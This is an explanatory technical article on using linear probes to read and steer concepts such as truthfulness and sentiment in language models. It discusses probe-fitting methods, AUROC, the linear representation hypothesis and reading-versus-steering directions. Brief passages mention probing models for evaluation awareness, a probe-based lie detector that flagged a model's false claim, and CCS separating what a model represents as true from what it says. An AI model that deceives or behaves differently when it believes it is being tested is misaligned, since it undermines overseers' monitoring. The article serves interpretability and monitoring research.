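# Linear probes as measurement axes: what a probe direction shows about a language model's internal state

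## What a linear probe is and how it came to be used as a scale

A linear probe is a weighted sum that researchers fit to the internal numbers of a neural network to predict some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true or a film review is favourable. The technique dates from the mid-2010s, and at first researchers used it almost entirely to sort inputs into classes. Later they began to use the same weights as a scale, giving every word in a conversation with a language model a number for honesty, fear or some other concept. A probe that sorts inputs very well can still measure a concept badly, because measurement has stricter requirements.

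### Activations and probes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, several thousand long in current models, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for each list and adds it to that list. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, write this step as r⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = r⁽ˡ⁾ + Δ⁽ˡ⁾, where r⁽ˡ⁾ is the list that enters layer l and Δ⁽ˡ⁾ is that layer's update. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies this total by a fixed matrix to get the odds of each possible next token.

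An activation usually means the residual-stream vector, which is the list of numbers at one token after one layer, though researchers sometimes also record activations from inside a layer. Layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at a full stop can contain a lot about the sentence before it. A text of 200 tokens in a model of 40 layers has 8,000 of these vectors, and a probe could take any of them as its input. The token and layer that the researcher picks are called the readout position.

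To fit a probe, the researcher collects labelled texts (the contrast set, for instance a hundred true statements and a hundred false ones), runs them through the model, records the activation h at the readout position, and looks for weights w and a bias b such that the score

s = w·h + b

comes out high for one group and low for the other. The dot means: multiply matching entries and add up the products. The model stays frozen throughout, and only w and b change. Several recipes exist for choosing w, and they can give quite different answers on the same data; the simplest subtracts one group's average activation from the other's.

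Geometrically, w is an arrow in the space of activations, called the probe direction. If w has length 1, then w·h is the projection of the activation h onto w, or how far h extends along it. Dividing the projection by the length of h gives the cosine of the angle between h and w. These two measures can rank activations differently. For example, let w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The activation (3, 4) has projection 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and (10, 0) has projection 6, so (10, 0) scores higher by projection. But (3, 4) has the higher cosine, 5/5 = 1, because it points exactly along w, while (10, 0) has cosine 6/10 = 0.6.

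Both numbers are correct. The activation (10, 0) extends 6 units along w and 8 units perpendicular to it, so its component along w is larger but makes up a smaller share of its length. The choice between the two measures matters whenever activations differ in length, as they can across tokens and layers.

Changing the bias b shifts both scores by the same amount, so their order and the gap of 1 between them stay the same. With b = 0 the scores are 5 and 6, with b = −5.5 they are −0.5 and 0.5, and with b = −10 both are negative. We therefore can't read a negative score on a fear probe as "not afraid" without knowing how its zero point was set.

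### Sorting and measuring

A classifier counts every example that scores above a threshold as positive, and its accuracy is the share of examples it classifies correctly. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) is a typical example of using AUROC to select probes. The study fitted 480 probes, one for each of 80 layers on each of six datasets, to separate test-like text from deployment-like text, and kept the probe with the best AUROC from each dataset.

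AUROC is a sensible way to choose a detector, but it doesn't measure whether a probe ranks degrees of anger correctly, which a scale must do. Suppose a probe scores two calm sentences 1 and 2, a mildly irritated one 3 and a furious one 9. In all four pairings of an angry sentence with a calm one, the angry sentence scores higher, so AUROC is 1. If the two angry scores were swapped, AUROC would still be 1, even though the probe would rank mild irritation above fury.

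An axis is a probe direction that researchers use without a threshold to measure how far activations lie along it. They need to test separately whether the axis orders examples correctly, using examples graded by how much of the probed property they have. They also need a reference point. For brain recordings, neuroscientists often use the activity before the stimulus. For example, *Dynamics and maintenance of categorical responses in primary auditory cortex*, a study of ferrets, subtracts baseline activity before projecting, so that zero on the axis represents baseline.

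Choosing a unit is harder, because a rise of 2 at layer 10 may not be as large as a rise of 2 at layer 30, on another axis, or in another model. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) counts a reading of a single neuron as a measurement only if it is reported with the population of texts behind it, its unit, the checks that rule out an artefact of the texts or the arithmetic, and (for comparisons across training) the smallest change it can resolve. Wilam subtracts the neuron's average on everyday input and divides by its standard deviation on that input, so a reading of 2 means two standard deviations above average. Wilam calculates the average and standard deviation separately for different kinds of position, because a neuron's everyday level at a function name on the first line of a program differs from its level at the same name twenty lines down. Even so, changing the mix of surrounding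 code moved the readings by a median of 2.34 times the noise from redrawing the prompts. The same arithmetic would work for projections, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be less sensitive.

Researchers can also use only the order of probe scores and ignore their units, which is a weaker claim and easier to defend. *Don't Ask* (2026) compared language models' numerical ratings of their own states with probe scores for the same concepts, using Spearman correlation, which depends only on ranks.

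### From watching layers to scanning tokens

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), at every layer of several image classifiers, with one output for each image class. They suggested thinking of these probes as thermometers that take readings at many places without disturbing the model, so the comparison with an instrument is as old as the name "probe". They measured each layer by its probe's error over a whole test set, and did not give individual photographs a reading. In ResNet-50, a network that names the objects in photographs, this error fell almost without a reversal from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block.

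They also reported that in a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, with random weights, the probes' error dropped from 8% to 2% as the images passed through the layers. Good probe performance therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned anything.

Language researchers took up the method to find out which grammatical and semantic properties their models encoded, and mostly reported accuracy. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviewed the results critically. An accuracy of 87.8, for example, means little without a baseline, because it depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model. Researchers had taken good accuracy as evidence that a representation was of high quality, or that the information in it was readable or extractable, often without defining these terms. Belinkov thought that probes could support relative claims about how easily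 a property can be extracted, but that absolute claims about quality were difficult to make. He also stressed that researchers train the probe after the model, on a different task. The probe's success establishes a correlation, but the model may not use the information the probe finds.

Neuroscientists had meanwhile developed something closer to a scale. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) showed two macaques a cloud of moving, coloured dots. A cue indicated whether the animal should report the motion or the colour. The researchers recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-neuron signals, most of them in separate sessions, and treated the activity of the whole population at each moment as one point in a high-dimensional space. They used regression to find four directions in this space, one each for the animal's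 choice, the motion, the colour and the context.

*Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* calls such a direction a regression axis. It is found by regressing each neuron's firing rate on the task variables and collecting one variable's coefficients across all neurons into a vector. The regression predicts activity from the variable, the reverse of a classifier probe. With a single yes-or-no variable, the vector is exactly the difference between the two groups' average firing rates.

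Mante and colleagues used graded stimuli, so they could check whether the motion axis put them in the right order. Each increase in motion strength moved the neural population further along the axis, in units that the caption of their main figure describes as arbitrary. When the monkey had to report colour, strong motion still moved the population further along the motion axis than medium-strength motion did when the monkey had to report motion. Yet this strong motion had almost no effect on the monkey's choice. The axis therefore measured motion in graded steps, but the size of the reading did not determine what the animal would do. In one of the two monkeys, the colour and choice directions overlapped so much that the researchers could not separate them.

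The projections also did not settle the mechanism. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted two kinds of model to prefrontal recordings from such a task, one in which the context changes the circuit's internal dynamics and one in which it subtly changes the inputs. Both kinds fitted the recordings equally well.

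In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues brought the per-token reading to language models, citing cognitive neuroscience as an inspiration. Their "reading vector" is a probe direction, usually the main axis of variation (the first principal component) among differences between paired activations, and the score is its dot product with an activation. To find a direction for honesty, they put true statements after instructions to be honest and after instructions to be dishonest, and collected activations at every token of the statement. The resulting direction distinguished the two conditions on held-out examples with over 90% accuracy.

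Zou and colleagues then scored each of the first 40 tokens of a model's reply at every layer, using one vector per layer for all token positions, and plotted the scores as a heat map. To make a lie detector, they flipped the sign of the honesty scores and summed them over the middle 20 layers, which gave one number per token. In one example, a student has thrown out the teacher's gradebook and is asked for his grade. The detector flagged the model's claim of a B+ instead of the true D−, but it also flagged phrases in which the model only discussed lying. A similar indicator for immorality flagged the words "use the gun" in a harmless output, and Zou and colleagues conceded that it may not reliably track intent, if there is any.

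This use of probes is very different from their use as thermometers in 2016. The accuracy figure measured how well the direction distinguished two instructions. The per-token readings rested on illustrative examples, and no one had graded those tokens for honesty. The contrast set consisted of true statements under different instructions, so the fitted direction could reflect the instruction as much as any lie. On a different task, judging which of two situations is preferable, Zou and colleagues went beyond correlation by adding each candidate direction to the model's activations to see whether the output changed. The direction from logistic regression, a standard way to fit a classifier, had the highest accuracy but hardly changed the output.

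### The linear representation hypothesis

A score along one direction can measure a concept only if the model stores that concept, at least roughly, along a direction. In its general form, this assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's current popularity to Elhage and colleagues, who proposed in 2022 that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space.

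The linear representation hypothesis is not very well defined. A strong version holds that all features are linear, and a weak version that some are. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples to the strong version, including evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Any single success confirms the weak version, and no failure can refute it. Lee and colleagues recommend that every claim specify the model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in what they count as the same representation.

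A linear probe can separate classes perfectly without putting them in order. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, a straight line can separate Monday from the other six, so a linear probe for "Monday" would classify every day correctly. But its scores would fall from Monday to the far side of the circle and then rise again, with Tuesday and Sunday tied, and no other single direction would put the week in order either.

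Saurez and colleagues attribute linear structure in language models to the architecture. The model's final step is a matrix multiplication, and parts of attention are linear too, so any feature that passes through such a step must occupy the same subspace in every context. To test this, they trained a small transformer with a non-linear output stage on modular division. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on its activations reached only about 20%. In some runs the network still learned a circular, Fourier-like solution, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded. Their theorem seems to me narrower than the paper's title suggests, because by definition it applies only to features that a linear step can recover.

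In their account, an activation is the feature's direction times its strength, plus everything else the model holds at that token. The projection is proportional to the strength only if everything else is nearly at right angles to the direction, and this condition matters for every axis. In the earlier example with w = (0.6, 0.8), the first coordinate might carry some unrelated property, such as how formal the text is. A very formal text with none of the target concept could have the activation (10, 0), which scores 6. That is higher than the score of 5 for the activation (3, 4), which lies exactly along the concept's direction.

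Feature directions also can't all be perpendicular if a model stores more features than its activation space has dimensions, so some must overlap a little. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the idea that features combine linearly in an activation from the idea that a linear readout can recover them. It proves that even when both are true, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

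*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarizes the evidence fairly. It describes the strong claim as almost certainly false for language models, but reports that directions approximate some human-interpretable features and often scale monotonically over a useful range. These properties are roughly enough for a direction to serve as a measurement axis, provided someone has checked that range.

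### Why the probe should be simple

If a linear probe fails, a small neural network may well succeed in its place. But the more a probe can compute for itself, the weaker a positive result is as evidence about the model. Alain and Bengio point out that no layer adds information about the input. Whatever is needed to recognize a lion in a photograph is already in the pixels. A powerful enough probe could recognize the lion from the pixels alone, but that probe would itself be an image classifier.

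Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues argue for the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. Their argument makes sense for that purpose, but someone may instead want to know whether the model has already put a concept into a simple, usable form.

A model of the board game Othello shows how linear and non-linear probes can differ. Lee and colleagues describe work in which Nanda and colleagues fitted linear probes to tell black pieces from white and got 62–75% accuracy. When they relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy at the fourth layer rose to 99%. A simplified example shows how this can happen. One number is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The piece's colour is the product of the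 two, which no weighted sum can reproduce. A non-linear probe can compute the product and recover the colour, even if the network never represented pieces as black or white.

A linear probe's accuracy owes less to the probe's own computation than a nonlinear probe's does. But with thousands of weights, a linear probe can still use anything that happens to correlate with the label, and linear probes did well even on Alain and Bengio's untrained network.

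Before treating a score as a claim about a model, one has to know what the researchers fitted the axis to, at which token and layer they read it, and how they turned many tokens into one number. One also has to know what else moves the score, as formality did in the toy example, and whether the model uses what the axis measures or the reading rises and falls with little effect on what happens next, like irrelevant motion in the monkeys' cortex. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) borrows generalizability theory from educational and psychological measurement to split an observed score into the parts that each element of the study's design contributes, such as the wording of the prompt.

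## Truthfulness and sentiment, where the best probe is not the mean difference

Different methods of fitting a probe can give very different directions from the same labelled texts. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of methods for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. The directions that separated the classes best were roughly 63 to 76 degrees away from the difference between the two classes' average activations, and they usually had a weaker effect when used to steer the models.

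### One contrast set, many directions

The simplest way to get a probe direction is to take the mean difference, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation of the positive examples and μ₀ is the average of the negative ones. Among directions of the same length, it gives the largest gap between the two classes' average scores. It is also often used for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behavior.

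A large gap between averages is of little use if the examples within each class spread even more widely along the same direction. The Fisher discriminant takes this spread into account. It uses the within-class covariance Σ_W, a square table with one row and one column for each coordinate of the activation. The diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates within a class, and the other entries record how far two coordinates rise and fall together. The discriminant direction is

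w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ,

the mean difference multiplied by the inverse of this table. It maximizes the variance of the scores between classes relative to their variance within classes. If both classes form bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

Logistic regression models the probability that an example is positive as σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and fits w and b to make the observed labels most probable. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and unlimited data, w points in the discriminant direction. But contrast sets often contain fewer examples than an activation has coordinates, so some flat boundary typically separates the training examples perfectly. In that case, as the penalty on large weights shrinks, w tends toward the direction with the widest empty margin between the classes. That direction depends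 on the few examples closest to the boundary.

The same shortage of data breaks the Fisher discriminant, because the estimated Σ_W shows no variance at all along many directions and so has no inverse. The usual repair is to add a constant λ to every diagonal entry:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix and ∝ means "proportional to". With a very large λ the covariance hardly matters and w_λ becomes the mean difference. With a small λ the correction for covariance is nearly complete. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate. At λ = τ, the estimated covariance counts as much as a perfectly round cloud with the same total variance. They need this unit because τ is about 0.01 in one of their models and 4,000 to 7,000 in another, which also means that raw scores from the two models are on very different scales.

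### An example with two coordinates

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂. The positive class has mean (1, 0) and the negative class has mean (−1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 4.1, and their covariance is 4. These numbers could arise if h₁ were the sum of the concept (+1 or −1), a shared noise term with variance 4, and a little noise of its own with variance 0.1, while h₂ contained the same shared noise and its own separate noise with variance 0.1, but not the concept.

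The mean difference is (2, 0), so a probe in that direction uses only h₁. Along h₁, the class averages are 2 apart and the standard deviation within each class is √4.1 ≈ 2.02, so the classes overlap heavily. For Gaussian classes with equal covariance, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the gap between the classes' average scores divided by the standard deviation within each class, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here d′ is 0.99 and AUROC is 0.76.

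The discriminant multiplies the mean difference, (2, 0), by the inverse of Σ_W, which is proportional to a matrix with 4.1 on the diagonal and −4 elsewhere. The result is proportional to (8.2, −8), or about (1, −0.98), so the score is h₁ − 0.98h₂. The subtraction removes nearly all of the shared noise. The class averages are still 2 apart, but the standard deviation falls to 0.44, which raises d′ to 4.5 and AUROC to 0.999. The probe puts almost as much weight on h₂ as on h₁, even though the two classes have the same average on h₂.

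This works only as long as h₂ keeps tracking the noise in h₁. In another kind of text, such as computer code, a token might have an h₁ of 0 and an h₂ of −2 for an unrelated reason. Its score would be 0 + 0.98 × 2 ≈ 1.95, roughly twice the positive class's average of 1. In the contrast set, an h₂ of −2 meant that low noise had also pulled h₁ down, so an h₁ of 0 was strong evidence for the concept, but that inference is wrong in the new text. Checking each coordinate separately would not catch the problem, because −2 is only about one standard deviation below the average of h₂.

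The regularised family shows the trade-off. Each direction in the table is scaled to have a weight of 1 on h₁, so the positive class's average score is 1 in every row.

| λ | Direction | AUROC | Score of the token (0, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | (1, −0.98) | 0.999 | 1.95 |
| 0.41 (0.1τ) | (1, −0.89) | 0.998 | 1.77 |
| 4.1 (τ) | (1, −0.49) | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 41 (10τ) | (1, −0.09) | 0.78 | 0.18 |
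| infinite (mean difference) | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0 |

The mean difference isn't safer in general. If another text raises the shared noise by 4, both coordinates and the mean-difference score rise by 4, twice the distance between the classes, while the discriminant score rises by only 0.1. Which axis is more reliable on new text depends on whether the noise there has the same structure as in the contrast set. AUROC on held-out examples from the same dataset can't show which will be more reliable, because those examples share the dataset's noise.

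### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and drew maps of the weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that a surgeon guided by such a map could remove the wrong tissue and miss the tissue that should be removed. In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second recording from the first, with weights 1 and −1, so a map of the weights would show both sensors as equally involved.

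Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter from a pattern, both of which have one number per coordinate. A filter contains the weights that multiply the data to extract a signal. A pattern describes how strongly, and with which sign, the signal appears in each coordinate. A linear probe is a filter, so its weights specify how to compute the score, not where the concept is in the activation.

The pattern follows from the filter in a few steps. Subtract the averages so that everything is centred on zero, and let s = w·h be the score. Now look for a vector a that describes the activation as

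h = a s + ε,

where the remainder ε has no correlation with the score. Multiply both sides by s and average over examples. The remainder drops out, and what is left is E[hs] = a Var(s), where E stands for the average and Var for the variance. Because s is itself w·h, the left-hand side equals Σ_h w, where Σ_h is the covariance of all the activations, both classes together. Therefore

a = Σ_h w / Var(s).

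Each entry of a is the slope from a regression of one coordinate on the score.

In the two-coordinate example with classes of equal size, the difference between the class averages adds 1 to the variance of h₁, so Σ_h has 5.1 and 4.1 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere. Multiplying Σ_h by the discriminant (1, −0.98) gives (1.20, 0). Dividing that by the variance of the score, which is also 1.20, gives the pattern (1, 0). The weight on h₂ is now zero, as it should be, because h₂ has nothing to do with the concept.

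The pattern of every Fisher discriminant is likewise proportional to the mean difference, so a researcher who scores tokens with the mean difference is using the discriminant's pattern as a filter. That filter has its own pattern, which is (1, 0.78) in the example. High scores on the mean-difference axis go together with high values of h₂ because both contain the shared noise. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that if a filter leaves noise in the score, the noise will also show up in the pattern.

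They tested the distinction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors, where they knew which sensors carried the signal. The weights of three logistic-regression classifiers correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44 to 0.76. Converting the weights into patterns raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. All the classifiers had large weights in a corner of the sensor grid where there was no signal, and these weights were stable enough across datasets to pass a significance test. Penalties that favour small or sparse weights did not prevent this. The covariance of each sensor with the class label, which requires no classifier, recovered the true pattern as well as the converted weights did.

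### Why reading and steering can need different directions

A pattern describes how activations change with the concept. This relationship is only a correlation, so pushing activations along the pattern may not change the model's behavior, even though the pattern seems a natural choice for steering. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) instead approaches the relation between reading and steering from the model's output step.

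In their setting, λ(x) is the activation after the last layer for a text x (not the constant λ in the regularised family), and γ(y) is the vector that the model stores for each possible next token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). If the only candidates are "king" and "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), so the difference between the two stored vectors is the weight vector of a linear probe for male versus female. Park and colleagues assume that many such word pairs share one direction, written γ̄_W for a concept W.

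A steering vector should change the odds for W when we add it to λ(x), but leave other concepts alone. Male versus female and English versus French can vary independently, and Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. If Z is the language concept, a steering vector v changes its log-odds in proportion to v·γ̄_Z, so this product should be zero. The reading direction γ̄_W often fails this test, because γ̄_W·γ̄_Z need not be zero. Steering along the gender probe could then also change the language.

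Their solution is the causal inner product, a different way of multiplying vectors that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) writes it as γ̄_Wᵀ M γ̄_Z, where M is the inverse covariance of the stored token vectors. The steering vector for W is then Mγ̄_W, and if W and Z are causally separable, its ordinary dot product with γ̄_Z is zero by construction. So in theory, multiplying the reading direction γ̄_W by M gives the steering direction, and the two are the same only if M leaves the direction of γ̄_W unchanged.

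Ordinary angles in this space are also not fully reliable. Take λ(x) = (1, 2) and γ(y) = (3, 1), whose product is 5. If we double the first coordinate of every λ(x) and halve the first coordinate of every γ(y), these vectors become (2, 2) and (1.5, 1), and their product is still 5. Every prediction stays the same, but the angles between directions change. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states the general result that any invertible matrix applied to one set of vectors can be offset by a matching change to the other, leaving the output probabilities the same.

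The theory covers only the last layer and, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes, only two-valued concepts that pairs of single tokens can express. Truthfulness has no such pairs. The supporting geometry may also be less informative than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of the paper behind the theory and a successor, reports that the perpendicular directions found for categories and hierarchies appear practically everywhere, including where they should not. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

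### Truthfulness and sentiment in three models

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the direction that reads a concept best also steers it best in the ordinary geometry of a middle layer. Earlier studies had compared two fixed directions, a trained probe and the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker tried 13 values of λ between 0.001τ and 1,000τ, plus the mean difference itself, in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They read activations at the last token of each text, in a layer a little before the middle. Using the last token did no worse than pooling over many tokens.

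The truthfulness experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with lists of true and false answers. Each input was a question followed by one answer. The directions were fitted on half of the questions and tested on the 2,938 answers to the other half. The sentiment experiment used 2,000 Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, again with half for fitting, and each input was the first 120 words of a review.

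To steer the model, they added a multiple of the same direction to its activations from the last token of the prompt onward. For truthfulness, they measured how much this raised the log-likelihood of the correct answer compared with the most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave it the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight negative ones.

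A direction could seem to steer well merely because it is applied more strongly and disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at strengths that produced the same side effect. They measured the side effect on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much a probability distribution has changed) between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering. For each model and concept, they matched the divergence that the mean difference produced at a standard strength. This controls for disturbance only on neutral text, so one direction could still disrupt the task itself more than another.

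The best probes had λ close to τ and an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best directions for steering were much closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. In all six combinations of model and concept, the directions that tied for best at steering were nearer to the mean difference than those that tied for best at probing. In Gemma, the most extreme case, the mean difference hardly separated the classes, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but steering along it still changed the model's behaviour.

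For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the mean difference, and no direction clearly steered better than the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27–56% better.

### When probe and steering use the same text

Much of this contrast between the concepts arose because probing and steering used different texts. In the sentiment experiment, the probe used long reviews, while steering used short prompts with an added phrase. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment using the steering prompt for both. For truthfulness, they removed an instruction that had appeared only in the steering prompts. The table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect, with results for the original texts before the arrow and for the matched texts after it. Sadeghi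 and Becker chose the intermediate direction on one part of the test data and measured its effect on another.

| Concept | Model | Direction at λ = τ | Best intermediate direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.21 → 0.29 | 1.01 → 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 → 0.19 | 1.10 → 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 → 1.30 | 1.07 → 1.87 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.76 → 0.22 | 1.31 → 1.03 |
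| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 → 0.34 | 1.56 → 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 → 0.54 | 1.27 → 0.99 |

For sentiment, the advantage of an intermediate direction disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The ratios for truthfulness in Gemma were large because the mean difference lost about two thirds of its effect without the instruction. In all six cases, the best steering directions still lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did. That ordering seems reliable, but the size of any gain from an intermediate direction depends heavily on the set-up. The control also changed more than one thing at a time. For sentiment, it shortened the texts as well as matching them, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

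Sadeghi and Becker propose that good probes steer weakly because the model's behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. If so, the effect equals the strength of the push times the cosine between its direction and the mean difference. At the probe end of the family, this cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as one along the mean difference, too little to make up for the loss. This account correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six cases. But it underestimated the effect of most directions in Gemma, and of the intermediate directions for sentiment in the other two models, so some other components of the push must also affect behaviour.

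Repeating the measurements at ten depths in each model gave the same ordering in 59 of 60 combinations. The exception was an early layer of LLaMA where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all. Near the end of LLaMA, a probe could still read truthfulness very well, but steering with the mean difference had almost no effect. The best probe's AUROC was 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28, while the steering effect of the mean difference fell from 0.455 to 0.011. The permitted side effect differed between layers, so the two steering effects are not strictly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

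### Carrying directions from one model to another

Reading and steering directions also need different rules when researchers move them between models. Coordinate 17 in LLaMA has no relation to coordinate 17 in Gemma, so Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 neutral texts to fit a linear map M from the activations of one model, A, to those of another, B. A steering direction is a displacement, so a direction v in A becomes Mv in B. A probe turns an activation into a number. To use A's probe on B, we translate B's activation h into A's space with the reverse map R, then apply the probe's weights w. Since w·(Rh) = (Rᵀw)·h, the new probe is Rᵀw, where Rᵀ is R with rows and columns swapped.

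With the correct rule, probes from the other two models kept 86–91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes. With the rule for steering directions, they kept between −10% and 17%, so they performed about as well as guessing.

Over all pairs of models and both concepts, the transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC, and the transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the target's own steering effect. The probes kept more than the mean differences in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of this advantage arises because AUROC changes little near its ceiling. A probe with an AUROC of 0.97 can lose a third of its d′ and still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. The transferred probes kept 65–79% of the target probe's d′, and by that measure they did better in 9 of 12 comparisons.

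Even that count overstates the evidence, because all 12 comparisons involve the same three models. Nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts much worse than neutral text, so this poor fit may explain some of the loss in steering.

Comparing axes by their angle can mislead, because two directions can be almost perpendicular and still have similar effects. When the researchers transferred the sentiment direction from LLaMA or Qwen to Gemma, its cosine with Gemma's own mean difference was slightly below zero, but it still produced about 70% of the steering effect. This is probably because most of the length of Gemma's mean difference has nothing to do with sentiment.

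### A direction for "unknown"

Sadeghi and Becker added a third concept, "unknown", using 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset. A question counted as unknown if the model gave no correct answer in six attempts. Steering toward "unknown" increased how often the models answered "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where their wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points on questions where they kept repeating the same wrong answer.

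The split between reading and steering was less clear here, since in Qwen and Gemma the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. The concept's name is also broader than the labels justify. Between 68% and 92% of the "unknown" examples were questions the model had already declined to answer, so the mean difference mostly separates questions a model will decline from questions it will answer correctly. The probe also did not distinguish varying errors from repeated ones any better than the entropy of the first answer token, a measure of uncertainty that requires no access to activations.

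All these findings come from three models of moderate size and from directions computed by formula, so a probe trained by logistic regression on few examples might behave differently. The steering measures track changes in likelihood, and making the true answer more likely does not always change which answer the model gives. Sadeghi and Becker fitted and tested every truthfulness direction on TruthfulQA alone, and they cite earlier evidence that truthfulness probes from one dataset can generalize poorly to others.

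## Truth directions and what their training labels leave open

The statement "The city of Paris is in France" is true. It is also something most people would say, a probable string of words, and a fact that language models recall easily. A probe trained to separate statements like this one from obvious falsehoods could pick up any of these properties, because they all correlate with the label. Since 2022, researchers have tried to find out which of these properties such probes measure, mostly by testing the probes on texts that have some of the properties but not others.

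### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out what a model represents as true even when its output is false. They used no human labels because they expected them to become less reliable as models answer harder questions. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), instead looks for a direction with one of truth's logical properties: a statement and its negation can't both be true.

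CCS needs only a set of yes-no questions. Each question appears twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", so exactly one of the two versions is true. The researchers record an activation for each version. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions. Without this step, a probe could satisfy the logic simply by detecting the word "Yes". A linear probe followed by σ, as in logistic regression, then gives a probability p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimizes the average over all questions of

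(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. A probe that always gives 0.5 would meet that condition, so the second term penalizes pairs in which neither number is close to zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. One that always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and one that always gives 0 has a loss of 1 + 0 = 1.

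On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. The CCS loss doesn't distinguish a direction for "true" from one for "false", so Burns and colleagues counted whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on each test set. When they began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. In that case the probe was clearly not just reproducing the answer the model was about to give. The misleading prompt had little effect on most of the other models, however, so the evidence comes mainly from one model.

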